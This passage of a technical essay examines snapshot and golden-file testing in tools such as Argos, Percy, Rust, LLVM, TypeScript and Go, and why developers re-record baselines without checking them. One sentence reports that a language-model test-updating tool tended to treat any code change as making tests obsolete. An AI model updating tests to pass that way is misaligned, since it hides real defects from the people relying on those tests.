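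The person named in the record may not have made the judgement. Argos' *Review builds with AI agents* explains how an agent can compare the screenshots with the purpose of the pull request and, if the user asks, submit an approval. The agent needs a user's credentials to submit it, and Argos attributes the review to that user. BrowserStack's plugin for coding agents recommends decisions, but a person must confirm each one.

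### Acceptance without a reviewer

Hosted services also accept some images automatically. After a reviewer approves a change, Percy carries the approval forward to later builds on the same branch if the snapshot stays identical. In BrowserStack's example, a reviewer approves a button's change from blue to green, and the next build keeps that approval. If the button then turns red, Percy requires a new review. It requires another when the button goes back to green, because it checks for approval only in the previous build. Argos also carries approvals forward and labels these reviews as automatic.

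Carrying an approval forward saves a reviewer from judging the same change twice, but automatically approving a branch can create a baseline that nobody has judged. By default, Argos automatically approves builds on the project's main branch, but never those attached to a pull request, according to Argos' *Baseline build*. Argos treats merging into the main branch as approval. BrowserStack's *Git* recommends the same setting for Percy when a team reviews code before it reaches that branch, on the grounds that a second visual review adds nothing.

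That is reasonable if somebody looked at the images the first time. If the visual check is optional and a developer merges without opening it, the next main-branch build contains the button without its label and becomes an approved baseline. Argos bars rejected builds from becoming baselines, but if someone merges a rejected pull request anyway, the main branch gets a new build with no rejection attached, which could become a baseline under the documented rules. Teams can turn automatic approval off in both services, but they then have to review main-branch builds as well.

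First recordings need attention too. Sauce Labs marks a new baseline "For Review" and requires a user to accept it. Argos calls a build with nothing to compare against an orphan and counts it as approved. A team that wants to start without a review has to accept this for a project's first build, but it can happen again later. Argos searches back through 5,000 commits for a baseline. If a test suite runs so rarely that its last eligible build is further back, its next build is an orphan, and any defects introduced since then can enter the new baseline without a comparison.

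Some teams may automate the decision with their own scripts. *Cypress + Percy Visual Regression (GitHub Actions)*, a demonstration project, calculates how much a Percy build has changed and approves or rejects it according to a threshold. Unlike a difference within Playwright's tolerance, which normally leaves the old baseline in place, an approved change can become the new baseline, so a series of small changes could add up to a large one without any of them crossing the threshold.

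### What the picture leaves out

Even if a reviewer has compared every pixel and the invoice page looks exactly as the designer intended, its "Pay now" button may do nothing. If a developer accidentally removes the code that handles the click, the button looks the same and the screenshot test passes. Detecting this requires a test that presses the button and checks the result. An example from Playwright clicks a submit button and then asserts that the page's status reads "Submitted".

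A screenshot also shows only what was on the screen when the tool captured it. Playwright normally captures only the visible part of the page, so the image leaves out a broken form further down. It skips short animations to their final frame, so a menu that stutters as it opens looks the same as one that opens smoothly.

An image also cannot show what a screen reader will announce. A developer can make an element look like a button without marking it up as one. Playwright's `toMatchAriaSnapshot` checks for this by comparing a text description of the page's accessible elements, such as headings, text boxes and their names, with a stored one. In the invoice example, it could catch the missing "Pay now" label however few pixels the label occupied. The stored description is also a baseline, though, so `--update-snapshots` can re-record it along with the image.

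## Expected-output files in compiler test suites

A compiler translates the code people write into another form, such as machine instructions, and reports an error when a program breaks the language's rules. Compiler developers test it by running it on thousands of small programs and comparing the results with stored output. *Progress on TypeScript 7* (Rosenwasser, 2025) reports that TypeScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript with types, had around 20,000 compiler test cases in late 2025, and that about 6,000 of them produced at least one error.

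Stored output suits compiler testing because a language's definition leaves much of what a compiler prints open. The definition determines whether a program is valid and what it should do when it runs, but it rarely prescribes the wording of error messages and usually allows many correct sequences of instructions. Few developers could write 30 lines of generated code in advance, but they can often tell whether the compiler's output is reasonable.

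This freedom also makes legitimate re-recordings very common. If somebody improves the wording of a common error message, every test that triggers it needs a new baseline, even though the old baseline was correct. Compiler projects have therefore had to find ways to re-record baselines in bulk and still notice mistakes.

### Rust: annotations that blessing leaves alone

The Rust project uses the name "UI tests" for tests that mostly check the text its compiler prints in the terminal. The Rust compiler's guide to UI tests describes each one as a Rust source file with the expected output beside it, in a `.stderr` file for errors and warnings. The guide's smallest example uses a name, `boom`, that the program never defines:

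```
fn main() {
    boom //~ ERROR cannot find value `boom` in this scope [E0425]
}
```

If this file were called `boom.rs`, the stored output in `boom.stderr` would look roughly like this:

```
error[E0425]: cannot find value `boom` in this scope
  --> $DIR/boom.rs:2:5
   |
LL |     boom
   |     ^^^^ not found in this scope

error: aborting due to 1 previous error
```

Developers don't normally write the second file themselves. They run the tests with the `--bless` option, which stores the compiler's current output. According to the guide, they should then inspect the result by hand. Blessing re-records the expected output, much as Jest's update command does. Unlike Jest, Rust's test runner treats a missing file as empty expected output, so a developer who deletes `boom.stderr` gets a failing test instead of a fresh baseline.

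Before comparing output, the runner replaces details that vary for uninteresting reasons. In the example, `$DIR` stands for the folder that holds the test, and `LL` for the line number next to the quoted code. The runner keeps the position after the file name, so the test can still detect an error that points to the wrong place. The guide says that keeping all line numbers would be ideal, but that small edits to the source would then cause large differences and more merge conflicts. The project accepts a slightly weaker comparison in exchange for fewer meaningless changes to bless.

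The comment after `boom` is an error annotation. It gives the line, the kind of message and part of the message's text. `boom.stderr` already contains all of this, but Rust still requires the annotation. According to the guide, `.stderr` files are usually generated automatically, so stating the error twice helps to avoid mistakes.

If a change to the compiler moves this error from line 2 to line 1, both checks fail. Running `--bless` stores the wrong position in `boom.stderr` but doesn't change the comment, so the test still fails. To make it pass, the developer has to fix the compiler or move the annotation to a line where it plainly doesn't belong, which someone could do deliberately but is unlikely to do by accident.

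By default, annotations must cover every error and warning, so an unexpected extra error also fails the test. Notes and help messages are less protected, because a test can leave out all annotations of either kind, but if it includes one, it must cover every message of that kind. If the compiler began advising users to replace `boom` with some unrelated name, the bad advice might appear only in `boom.stderr`, and blessing would accept it. A short annotation such as `ERROR cannot find` would also still match after many changes to the rest of the sentence. According to the guide, annotations should include the important part of the message.

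The test source also determines whether compilation should succeed. By default, UI tests require a compile error, but a special comment called a directive can change this. If the compiler mistakenly started to accept the undefined name, blessing its now empty output would not make the test pass, because the test would still require a compile error. The `run-pass` directive makes the runner compile the program, run it and require an exit code of 0.

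The Rust compiler's error messages often suggest a correction, which allows an even better check. An earlier edition of Rust's guide explains how a test can apply these suggestions to its own source code. The runner compares the corrected program with a stored `.fixed` file and then compiles it. Developers usually generate the `.fixed` file with `--bless` as well, so they could bless a bad correction, but the test still fails if the corrected program doesn't compile.

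### LLVM: written and generated checks

LLVM is a collection of compiler components that several languages share, including Rust and, through the Clang compiler, C and C++. Many of its tests are written in LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level language between source code and machine instructions. The expected output usually sits in comments inside the test, and a tool named FileCheck searches the real output for it. The testing guide from LLVM includes a real test, `ident.ll`, that joins two small input files and passes the result to FileCheck. One input carries the labels "Compiler V1" and "Compiler V2", the other carries "Compiler V3", and the joined file should contain all three. The test has one check line for the list that holds the labels, and one for each label:

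```
; CHECK-DAG: "Compiler V1"
; CHECK-DAG: "Compiler V2"
; CHECK-DAG: "Compiler V3"
```

The `CHECK-DAG` lines may match in any order, and FileCheck ignores the rest of the output. A person can work out these lines from the test's purpose without running anything, so they are assertions rather than a baseline.

Larger tests would need dozens of such lines, and LLVM has scripts that run the compiler and write the check lines from whatever it currently produces. A test with generated checks is a snapshot test whose baseline is stored in its comments. The script puts a note at the top of the file saying the checks were generated, so later readers know that nobody derived them by hand. With the `-u` option, the script first confirms that this note is present and names the right script. Developers can protect hand-written checks by putting "NOTE: Do not autogenerate" on the first line, and the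 guide suggests explaining why.

LLVM has become more favourable to generated checks over time. The commit message *update llc test checks* (2015), which introduced the first script for generating them, describes the script as a fast way to get output into a test, not an authority on what a good test is. The message tells users to clean up the generated lines by hand every time they generate them. The current guide recommends generated checks "whenever feasible".

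The guide's stated reason is to save manual work on large tests. A second argument follows from a complaint in *Toolchain testing* (2021), a toolchain developer's blog post, about tests that check too little. The post criticises a patch to LLVM's linker, the program that combines compiled files into one. The patch stopped the linker from failing when it had no object files to examine, but its new test only ran the linker and discarded the result. The post proposes checking the value that the repaired function calculates, since the test has to produce it anyway. A script that recorded the output file's header would have captured this value without anyone having to think of it.

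It would have captured everything else in the header too, and the same post lists checking too much as a fault. Such tests are harder to read, they overlap, and they fail after unrelated changes, so whoever made the change has to spend seconds or minutes updating them. The post makes this point about tests in general, but generated checks seem especially prone to the problem, because the script can't distinguish the lines the test is meant to check from the others it copies.

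Some of the noise came from the scripts, which gave unnamed values in LLVM code numbered names such as `TMP1` and `TMP2`. Regenerating the checks could renumber them throughout a test. Nicolai Hähnle calls the result a "spuriously large diff" in LLVM's history for one of the scripts. His change keeps the names stable by default, so a reviewer can look for a wrong instruction among the few lines that changed instead of among, say, 50 renumbered ones.

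Hand-written checks can also go wrong. In an example from LLVM's guide, a test requires that `load`, the instruction for reading memory, does not appear in the output. The first line of that output contains the input file's path, so storing the test in a folder called `download` makes it fail even when the compiler works correctly.

On balance, the recommendation looks sound for LLVM, partly because the project doesn't rely on these tests alone. It also compiles and runs a suite of whole programs and compares what they print with reference output. If a wrong instruction got into a generated check, the small test would pass, but a program that used the instruction might print the wrong answer. The language's definition largely determines what such a program should print, whichever instructions the compiler chooses. However, the suite can only catch faults that its programs trigger.

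### Committing the old output first

LLVM's developers have a custom that makes generated checks much easier to review. Before changing the compiler, they commit the new test with the output the compiler gives now, even if that output is wrong. Imagine that LLVM did not yet know that adding zero to a number has no effect. A developer who wanted to teach it this would first commit a test like the following, slightly simplified from what a script would write:

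```
; FIXME: Adding zero should disappear.
define i32 @add_zero(i32 %x) {
; CHECK-LABEL: @add_zero(
; CHECK-NEXT:    %r = add i32 %x, 0
; CHECK-NEXT:    ret i32 %r
  %r = add i32 %x, 0
  ret i32 %r
}
```

The last three lines are the input, and the check lines record that the compiler leaves the addition in place. The test passes. The developer then commits the improvement to the compiler together with regenerated checks, and version control shows this:

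```
-; FIXME: Adding zero should disappear.
 define i32 @add_zero(i32 %x) {
 ; CHECK-LABEL: @add_zero(
-; CHECK-NEXT:    %r = add i32 %x, 0
-; CHECK-NEXT:    ret i32 %r
+; CHECK-NEXT:    ret i32 %x
```

Because the developer committed the test before the improvement, a reviewer can see the effect of the change in the second commit's diff. If both had been added in one commit, the reviewer would have seen only the final checks, all of them new. The custom also exposes side effects, because if the improvement had changed a second function in the same file by mistake, that function's check lines would appear in the diff too.

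The scripts' instructions protect this separation when tests already exist. A header comment in LLVM's *update_test_checks.py* tells developers who have a finished patch to save it and revert it before they refresh the checks. Old check lines may be out of date for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a new output format in the script, and refreshing them against the unpatched compiler puts those changes in a separate commit. The Ruff commit had a similar purpose.

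The guide also applies the practice to miscompiles, where the compiler generates code that does the wrong thing, and to missed optimisations. It excludes tests that make the compiler crash or run forever, since those produce no usable output. Under the guide, developers should add a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment where they expect the output to change, and remove it once the problem is solved.

People with commit access may push these preparatory tests to the main branch without prior review. This saves time and is reasonable, because the commit doesn't change the compiler and the next one is reviewed. But one person can then add a wrong baseline to LLVM on their own judgement. If that person forgets the comment and never finishes the patch, the test looks like any other passing test.

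### TypeScript: five views of one program

A single TypeScript test can have several baselines. TypeScript's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, from version 5.2, lists five kinds of file: the generated JavaScript, the errors, the type of every expression, the symbol behind every name and, on request, a map from the generated code back to the source. A single test can also contain several source files, as in this small example:

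```
// @filename: sender.ts
export function notify() {}

// @filename: main.ts
import { notify } from "./sender";
var x = notify();
```

The function `notify` returns nothing, so the `.types` baseline would record the type of `x` as `void`. A developer who changes how the compiler follows imports might accidentally turn that type into `any`, which switches off most checking for `x`. The program would still compile without errors and produce the same JavaScript. Only the `.types` file would change, so a test that checked only for error messages would miss the fault.

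Each test run writes its output to a folder called `local`, and the accepted baselines are in one called `reference`. The developer compares the two folders, then runs `hereby baseline-accept` to replace the reference files with the new results (`hereby` is the project's build task runner). As with Insta's pending files, new results stay out of the reference folder until the developer accepts them, but the command does not prompt for each file. According to the guide, contributors should validate the changes carefully, because baseline changes that look unrelated "can be clues about something you didn't think of".

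*Toolchain testing* treats the same kind of change as a nuisance. Both views can be right, since an unrelated difference may be a renumbered variable or the first sign that `x` has lost its type. With a comprehensive baseline, someone has to find out which it is, and TypeScript's maintainers evidently consider that work worthwhile.

TypeScript has also automated the bulk update, in a server job that a maintainer starts by hand. The job, defined in *accept-baselines-fix-lints.yaml*, deletes every reference baseline, runs all the tests, ignores any failures, accepts the results, and commits and pushes them under the name "TypeScript Bot". It has to ignore failures because every deleted baseline would otherwise stop it. The job prints the full difference into its log before committing, but it doesn't wait for anyone to read it. The update is therefore silent unless someone examines the commit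 afterwards, and the standard commit message, "Update Baselines and/or Applied Lint Fixes", would give that person little help.

### A port with an outside reference

In 2025 Microsoft announced that it was rewriting the TypeScript compiler in Go, and the rewrite shipped as TypeScript 7.0 in July 2026. During the rewrite, developers could use the old compiler to determine what the new one should output, whereas most users of snapshot tests have no second program to check against.

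TypeScript's *Contributing* explains that the port's repository contains the original TypeScript repository, fixed at the version that the developers are porting. The tests run the original repository's test cases through the new compiler. Where the two compilers' outputs differ, the difference is saved as a baseline in a `.diff` file. TypeScript's *copilot instructions*, a guide for GitHub's coding assistant, says that a reduction in these files is ideal because it shows the port converging with the original.

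If the port reported `any` for `x` where the original reported `void`, a developer could carelessly run `baseline-accept` and the test would pass. But the update would also add a `.diff` file or lengthen an existing one, so a reviewer could see that the port had diverged from the original.

The method misses any bug that the port copied faithfully from the original compiler, because no `.diff` would appear. The team never aimed to eliminate every `.diff` file. Some differences are intentional, because the team simplified how the compiler checks plain JavaScript files.

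Rosenwasser reported in December 2025 that TypeScript 6.0 produced errors in roughly 6,000 test cases, and that the new compiler also produced at least one error in all but 74 of them (about 1.2%). He attributed all 74 to known unfinished work or known intentional changes. This count is less strict than the baselines because it treats the compilers as agreeing whenever both report an error, even if the errors differ. It also excludes the roughly 14,000 cases in which TypeScript 6.0 reported no errors. The count supports his claim that the port was nearly complete, but it doesn't show that the outputs matched.

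By the time of release, the TypeScript team was also running the new compiler on public projects from GitHub. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) says this testing finds issues in real code and exposes gaps in the core test suite. Those projects weren't written to match any baselines, so they can reveal problems that no stored file covers.

### Go: an update flag that each project writes itself

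Go's standard testing package has no snapshot feature. Developers usually build their own from a few lines of code and, by convention, name the flag that re-records the baselines `-update`. The invoice test might look like this, with error handling left out:

```
var update = flag.Bool("update", false, "update .golden files")

func TestInvoice(t *testing.T) {
	got := invoice(order)
	if *update {
		os.WriteFile("testdata/invoice.golden", got, 0o644)
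	}
	want, _ := os.ReadFile("testdata/invoice.golden")
	if !bytes.Equal(got, want) {
		t.Errorf("got %s, want %s", got, want)
	}
}
```

Without the `-update` flag, the test compares the stored file with the current output. With `go test -update`, it first overwrites the file with the current output and then compares the two, so it passes. The test has no separate CI mode or review screen unless the project adds them. The mechanism is easy to understand because all of it is visible in the test, but each project can make its own mistakes in implementing it.

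The developers of gopls, the program that provides Go features such as completion in code editors, used a script that deleted the old golden files and then ran the tests with the `-golden` flag to create new ones. Deleting first removes files that no test uses any more, but it is safe only if the tests can recreate all the others.

In March 2021, pjweinb reported in *x/tools/gopls* that following the project's instructions for rebuilding the golden files had deleted six of them and modified four, even though nothing in gopls had changed. The six belonged to tests of analyzers, the parts of gopls that look for faults in code and propose corrections. According to a later comment, these tests had no support for rebuilding their files, but the script deleted them along with the rest. The tests then failed because their expected output was gone.

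The comment suggested either changing the script to delete golden files only in the folder whose tests can rebuild them, or adding rebuilding to the analyzer tests. It also described a newer problem with a test that used one of two summary files, depending on whether Go's type parameters were enabled. Each update rebuilt the file for the current setting and deleted the other, so no single run could produce both. A maintainer closed the issue in September 2023 as redundant with another one.

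The deletions did little lasting harm, because a missing golden file made the tests fail and version control still had the old copies. The four modified files in the report are perhaps more worrying. pjweinb noted that they made no difference to the test results, so the tests apparently passed with either version and did not check what had changed.

The report also suggests testing the update mechanism by re-recording every baseline in an unmodified copy of a project, which takes little effort and should change nothing. If something does change, either the baselines are out of date or the update command does something its users don't expect. It is better to learn that before the command's output is mixed with a real change.

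### Recording a known bug

Sometimes a developer stores wrong output knowingly and wants everyone to be aware of it. Rust has a directive for this purpose, which goes in the source file of the test:

```
//@ known-bug: #123, #456
```

The numbers refer to issues, the entries in Rust's public list of reported problems. The `.stderr` file holds whatever the faulty compiler prints. Rust's guide gives two reasons for keeping such a test. Whoever fixes the bug has a test ready, and if an unrelated change fixes it, the test fails, which tells developers they may be able to close the issue. If there is no issue yet, the developer can write `unknown` in the directive, although the guide recommends opening one.

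Suppose the compiler wrongly rejects a valid program and prints an error. A developer who blesses the output without reading it stores that error in a `.stderr` file. Another developer, who has investigated the bug, stores an identical file but also adds the directive, which is one line in the test source. Both have created a wrong baseline, but only the first has made a silent update.

The directive is most useful when a change to the compiler makes the error disappear and the test fails. It tells the developer who made the change that the old output was wrong, and they can read the issue to see what the right output would be. Without the directive, they would reasonably assume that the compiler has stopped reporting an error it should report, and they might put the bug back.

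A `known-bug` test lacks one of Rust's safeguards, error annotations. The guide forbids them there, presumably because an annotation would present the faulty message as the expected one. The test still has a `.stderr` file and still requires compilation to fail. If someone changes the faulty message without fixing the bug, blessing will store the new text under the old issue number, which is harmless if the issue still describes the problem. If the new message is wrong in a different way, the label becomes misleading, and no test failure will reveal this.

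LLVM's "FIXME" is a plain comment whose detail depends on its author, though the guide recommends referring to the relevant bug report if one exists. In the TypeScript port, contributors fixing a bug first write a test that shows it, accept the faulty baseline and commit, then fix the bug and accept the baseline again. The instructions don't ask for a label on the first baseline. It hardly needs one if the fix follows in the same pull request, because the fix replaces the wrong output before anyone else relies on it. If somebody merges the test without a fix, the `.diff` file may still show that the port's output differs from the original's, but not whether the difference is a bug or intentional.

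Projects without a special directive can do the same thing by hand. If the shop can't fix the double discount right away, a developer could leave 81.00 in the baseline and write the issue number and the correct total, 90.00, in a comment beside the test. The snapshot test will fail once the bug is fixed, and whoever sees the failure will know from the comment that 90.00 is correct.

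## Why developers accept new baselines without checking them

Snapshots rarely come with a comment giving the correct output. A developer who sees 81.00 where the baseline has 90.00 has to decide whether the code has regressed or the baseline is out of date. That may take a few seconds for one snapshot in familiar code. It takes far longer when 300 snapshots fail at once in code that other people wrote, but the developer can make them all pass with one command.

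### Regression or outdated baseline?

When a snapshot test fails, a developer who wrongly blames the baseline is less likely to discover the mistake than one who wrongly blames the code. Re-recording the baseline makes the test pass, so the developer has no reason to look further. A developer who wrongly blames the code loses some time looking for a bug, but usually finds that somebody changed the output on purpose.

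Automatic test-repair programs have typically assumed that the test is at fault, so they are of little use to a developer who doesn't yet know whether it is. Other researchers have tried to predict the cause of a failure first. In *What Causes My Test Alarm?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2017) studied more than 14,000 failures from system tests of two communication systems at Huawei, after testers had identified the cause of each by hand.

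In the first project, 58.2% of the failures came from product defects and 15.5% from obsolete tests. In the second, 28.1% came from product defects, 46.7% from mistakes in the test scripts, and none from obsolete tests. Most of the rest came from wrong configuration, faulty equipment or other software. A tester who always assumed the test was obsolete would have been wrong about 85% of the time in the first project and every time in the second.

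Snapshot tests compare more of the output than these tests did, so they probably fail for harmless reasons more often. The shares also vary a lot between projects, so a team can't use another project's figure as a substitute for investigating its own failures. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of five automotive control units in which faulty tests or incorrect test specifications caused between 27% and 53% of failures.

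Investigating failures is slow, though. The Huawei testers had an average of 192 failures a day to explain in one project and 317 in the other, and the average log was over 900 lines long. Jiang and colleagues built a program that compared each new log with older ones and predicted the cause from the most similar. It was right 58.3% of the time in the first project and 65.8% in the second. In the first project, a tester could have scored about as well by attributing every failure to the product, although the program was better at distinguishing between causes. After two months of use at Huawei, its accuracy averaged 72%, which is good enough to decide who should look at a failure first but not to decide whether to overwrite a baseline.

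No failure in the same data had more than one recorded cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because testers who have confirmed one cause seldom look for another unless the test fails again. That habit is fairly safe with an ordinary test, because a second fault will usually make the test fail again after someone fixes the first.

A developer who has added a currency field may see it in the snapshot diff, correctly conclude that it explains the test failure, and re-record the snapshot. If the total in the same snapshot was also wrong, re-recording makes the wrong total the expected value. The test may then never fail again, and the developer has lost the only warning of the fault.

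It is also easy for developers to assume that a failing snapshot is just out of date. *REACCEPT* (2024), a paper about a tool that updates tests with a language model, reports that the model tended to treat any code change as making the related tests obsolete. That assumption has some basis, since developers often do change code and tests together. Similarly, a developer who has just edited the invoice code expects snapshots to fail, and when some do, the failures look like the expected ones.

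### The arithmetic of a large update

A simple calculation shows what a developer gives up by reading only some of the differences. Let *N* be the number of failing snapshots, *p* the share that contain a real defect, *s* the share of differences that the developer reads, and *r* the chance that they notice a defect in a difference they read. On average, *N·p* of the differences contain a defect. The developer catches a share *s·r* of those, so the expected number that get through is:

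```
missed = N · p · (1 − s · r)
```

In a hypothetical project, 300 snapshots fail and 1% of them contain defects. A developer who reads the differences spends ten seconds on each and has an 80% chance of noticing a defect.

| Share of differences read | Reading time | Expected defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 minutes | 0.6 |
| Half | 25 minutes | 1.8 |
| A tenth | 5 minutes | 2.76 |
| None | 0 minutes | 3 |

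Reading a tenth of the differences is barely better than reading none, but the table also shows why developers are tempted to stop early. Reading one difference catches 0.008 defects on average (1% times 80%), so a developer has to read 125 to catch one defect, which takes about 21 minutes. If only one snapshot in 1,000 contained a defect, the developer would have to read 1,250, which would take about three and a half hours. Developers know roughly how long the reading will take, but they don't know *p*, so they have to guess whether there are any defects to find.

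The formula counts snapshots that contain a defect, and one bug can affect many snapshots. If a bug appears in 60 of the 300 snapshots, a developer who reads a random sample of 30 has less than a 1% chance of missing it. If it appears in only three, the chance of missing it is about 73%. Sampling is therefore a decent way to check a change that should look the same everywhere, like the whitespace change in Ruff, but a poor way to find a single invoice with the wrong total.

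The formula also treats *r* as fixed, when it surely depends on what the developer has to read. A wrong price is harder to spot among 200 lines of changed markup than in a one-line difference, particularly for someone who has already read 250 similar differences. If *r* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a developer who read all 300 differences would miss 1.8 defects, as many as one who read only half of them with *r* still at 0.8. Developers who notice their attention slipping may reasonably conclude that reading on is a waste of time, even though the defects are still there.

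### How harmless failures lower the estimate

Developers have to guess *p* from experience, which is mostly of harmless failures. Suppose a new team member thinks that one difference in 20 contains a defect, about as firmly as if they had read 20 differences and found one. If the next 100 are harmless, their estimate falls from 5% to 0.8% (one in 120). After 400 harmless differences, it falls to about 0.2%.

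At the reading speed and detection rate in the table, the developer would at first expect to catch one defect every four minutes of reading. After seeing 100 harmless differences, they would expect each catch to take 25 minutes, and after 400, almost an hour and a half. At some point they will decide that other work is a better use of the time.

Lowering the estimate is reasonable if the evidence is sound, but a developer can easily count a difference as harmless without having read it. They run the update command, the tests pass, nobody complains, and nothing seems to have been wrong. If they re-record 300 snapshots this way and three contain defects, their estimate of *p* falls even though they have learned nothing about it. They then read less next time and are even less likely to notice a defect.

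Wrong baselines are unusually hard to notice. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) uses the term "silent horror" for bugs in tests that pass while the code is or may be incorrect, and names faulty assertions as their main cause. A wrong baseline likewise lets a test pass when the code is wrong. A customer may report the wrong total, but perhaps months later and to somebody else, so the developer who re-recorded the snapshot may never connect the complaint with that decision.

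The other problem is that *p* differs between kinds of change. A respondent to the survey by Fujita and colleagues complained that changing a class name, a label used for styling, breaks every related snapshot, including those that test some other part of the component. A developer who has seen hundreds of these failures knows much less about what to expect when somebody rewrites the discount calculation than when somebody changes a class name. But both kinds of failure appear in the same list, and the same command re-records both.

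Catching one defect would quickly correct the estimate. In the example, catching one after 400 harmless differences would roughly double it. But a developer has to read the differences to catch a defect, and a team that mostly runs its update command without looking has to wait until someone else reports one.

### What developers report

The most direct evidence that people accept baselines unread comes from asking them. Fujita and colleagues emailed 1,159 developers who had changed snapshot tests in the projects they studied. Sixty-six replied. The researchers excluded six who said they were not experienced in snapshot testing, which left 60, or 5.2% of those invited. An open question asked what problems the developers had with snapshot testing, and two researchers sorted the answers into categories. These are the ones that bear on unread updates:

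| Problem | Respondents | Share of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Results are hard to review or interpret | 17 | 28.3% |
| Tests fail when nothing is wrong (false positives) | 13 | 21.7% |
| The purpose of the test is unclear | 10 | 16.7% |
| It is easy to ignore issues and update by accident | 10 | 16.7% |
| Large or frequent changes put reviewers off | 2 | 3.3% |

The percentages probably understate how common these complaints were among people who answered the question. Only 45 of the 60 answers were usable, and of those, 38% found results hard to review and 22% mentioned ignored issues or accidental updates. The question was open-ended, so some respondents may also have had a problem and not thought to mention it. However, developers who were annoyed with snapshots may have been more willing to reply, which would inflate the percentages. About 95% of those invited did not respond, so the size of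 this effect is unknown.

The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. The two researchers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a third helped settle the disputes. One respondent wrote that snapshots can be so large that people end up with them "being ignored or updated without thought". Fujita and colleagues use that remark to illustrate both that snapshots are hard to review and that reviewers lose interest, but it would fit accidental updates just as well.

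In their discussion, Fujita and colleagues describe the 16.7% as developers who reported problems with unintentionally accepting incorrect changes, but the answers they quote describe only a risk. One developer wrote that it is easy to miss a relevant update when many snapshots change, and another that it is easy to commit an unintended change by accident. Neither said how often this had happened to them or whether the baseline turned out to be wrong.

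The respondents knew the method well. Of the 66 people who replied, 50 had programmed for more than ten years and 61 used Jest, so the answers represent experienced Jest users better than, for example, people who review screenshots or compiler output.

For the master's dissertation *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice*, Cruz (2024) reviewed what practitioners have published about snapshot testing outside academic journals and found similar complaints. Cruz searched Google for pages on its benefits or limitations, read the first 100 of about 18,600 results, and kept 50 that were relevant and came from credible sources, mostly experienced developers. Fragile tests were a complaint in 14 of these, lack of context in 11, overly large snapshots in eight, and the need to verify results by hand in six.

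These counts have no separate row for updating snapshots without looking. Cruz discusses it together with fragility and says that several of the documents mention it. One warns that developers can very easily update a snapshot without understanding why the test failed. The counts are weak evidence of how many developers do this, because they show only how many documents raised each point, and popular blog posts may repeat one another.

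Developers accept new baselines without checking them partly because snapshot failures lack context. A failed conventional assertion shows which expectation the code broke, while a failed snapshot shows everything that changed. One of the documents in Cruz's review notes that this makes it hard to see whether anything is wrong, especially for developers who don't know the component. One of the Fujita respondents wrote that snapshots often capture so much that they don't capture any intent.

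This is a particular problem in large organisations, where the person who sees the failure may not know what the output should be. Another respondent praised snapshot tests because they reveal when one team's change unexpectedly affects another team's code. This is useful, but it leaves the developer who made the change with a failing snapshot of a page they have never worked on. They can re-record it in a few seconds instead of waiting perhaps a day for the other team to answer.

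The developer may also expect a colleague to catch any mistake in code review, and the colleague may not look either. In January 2023, bytesofman (2023), in *[Cashtab] Make sure snapshot changes are included in code review* changed the set-up of Cashtab, a cryptocurrency wallet, so that reviewers would see changes to its snapshot files. bytesofman's reason was that snapshot changes should correspond to changes in the code. If a project hides those files from reviewers, only the person who runs the update command could notice a wrong baseline.

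### The case for easy updates

Developers like snapshot tests partly because snapshots are easy to update, which also lets developers re-record them without thinking. In the Fujita survey, ten respondents (16.7%) named easy updating as a benefit, and the same number complained about ignored issues and accidental updates. The published totals don't show whether the two groups overlapped.

One of the respondents who liked easy updating wrote that they no longer had to type out assertions and could verify them by looking. Another 16 respondents (26.7%) valued how easy it is to check the results, because the tool shows exactly what changed. Several said this helps in code review, since a colleague can see the effect of a change without running the program.

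Making updates laborious would not necessarily make developers more careful. If the 300 baselines were ordinary assertions that a developer had to correct by hand, at 20 seconds each, the work would take 100 minutes, and the developer could still copy every new value from the failure messages without asking whether it was right. In the same time, they could read all 300 snapshot differences twice. The update command frees time for checking, but nothing makes developers use it for that.

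Many updates also need little checking, such as one that adds a currency field to 40 invoices. If the total has also changed in one invoice, that invoice deserves attention, but a developer needs some way to tell it apart from the rest.

Even people with doubts about snapshots find uses for them. One writer on the blog of LogRocket, a software vendor, is less enthusiastic about the method than many, but found some legacy code that seemed a perfect match for it. Fujita and colleagues compared test suites with and without snapshots, and their measurements suggest that snapshot tests find faults that other tests miss. A team that gave up snapshots to avoid careless updates would also lose this ability to find faults.

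### What repositories and test logs show

Repository data doesn't depend, as surveys do, on what developers remember and choose to mention. In 2023 Shun Fujita and three co-authors published a study of snapshot tests in 569 open-source projects, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. In that study, 8.2% of commits updated snapshot files, according to *Our internship student Shun Fujita presented his research at ICSME 2023*, a summary by the NAIST laboratory where Fujita did the work.

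That is about one commit in 12, so developers on these projects re-record snapshots often. The figure doesn't show how many snapshots each commit changed, whether anyone read them, or whether the new output was right. The study also found that snapshot updates often accompany changes to the program's code. This is consistent with most updates following intended changes, but a developer who re-records the accidental double discount also commits the code and the snapshot together.

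The same 569 projects contained 34,866 snapshot tests, and Cruz read a random sample of 380. The median test was 14 lines long, a quarter had eight lines or fewer, and 29 (7.6%) had more than 53. Cruz concludes that snapshot tests are typically small, which seems to conflict with the complaints about their size.

The conflict disappears because Cruz counted lines of test code, and 233 of the 380 tests had their baseline in a separate `.snap` file, which the count excluded. A three-line test of this kind can have a baseline of several hundred lines, which the reviewer has to read when the output changes. The longest test in the sample was long because its baseline was inline and therefore counted. The figures reveal little about how much text people have to read when a snapshot fails.

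In 163 of the tests Cruz classified (42.9%), the snapshot was HTML, the markup that describes a web page. Developers often change HTML class names and nested containers in ways users may never notice, so these snapshots are likely to produce many of the harmless failures that make people stop reading the diffs. Cruz classed only 20 tests (5.3%) as combining a snapshot with an ordinary assertion, which could have helped the developer identify more precisely what had gone wrong.

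Finally, Cruz looked at how often snapshot tests fail in CI, using public logs available for 260 of the projects. The logs covered 21,910 runs, of which 6,402 failed. Cruz used a script to search the logs for snapshot error messages and attributed 1,129 of the failures to snapshot tests.

These 1,129 failures are 5% of all runs and 17.6% of failed runs, a substantial share for one type of test. Cruz mistakenly describes them as 5% of the failures and finds that surprisingly low for a method with a reputation for fragility. The corrected figure does little to weaken that reputation.

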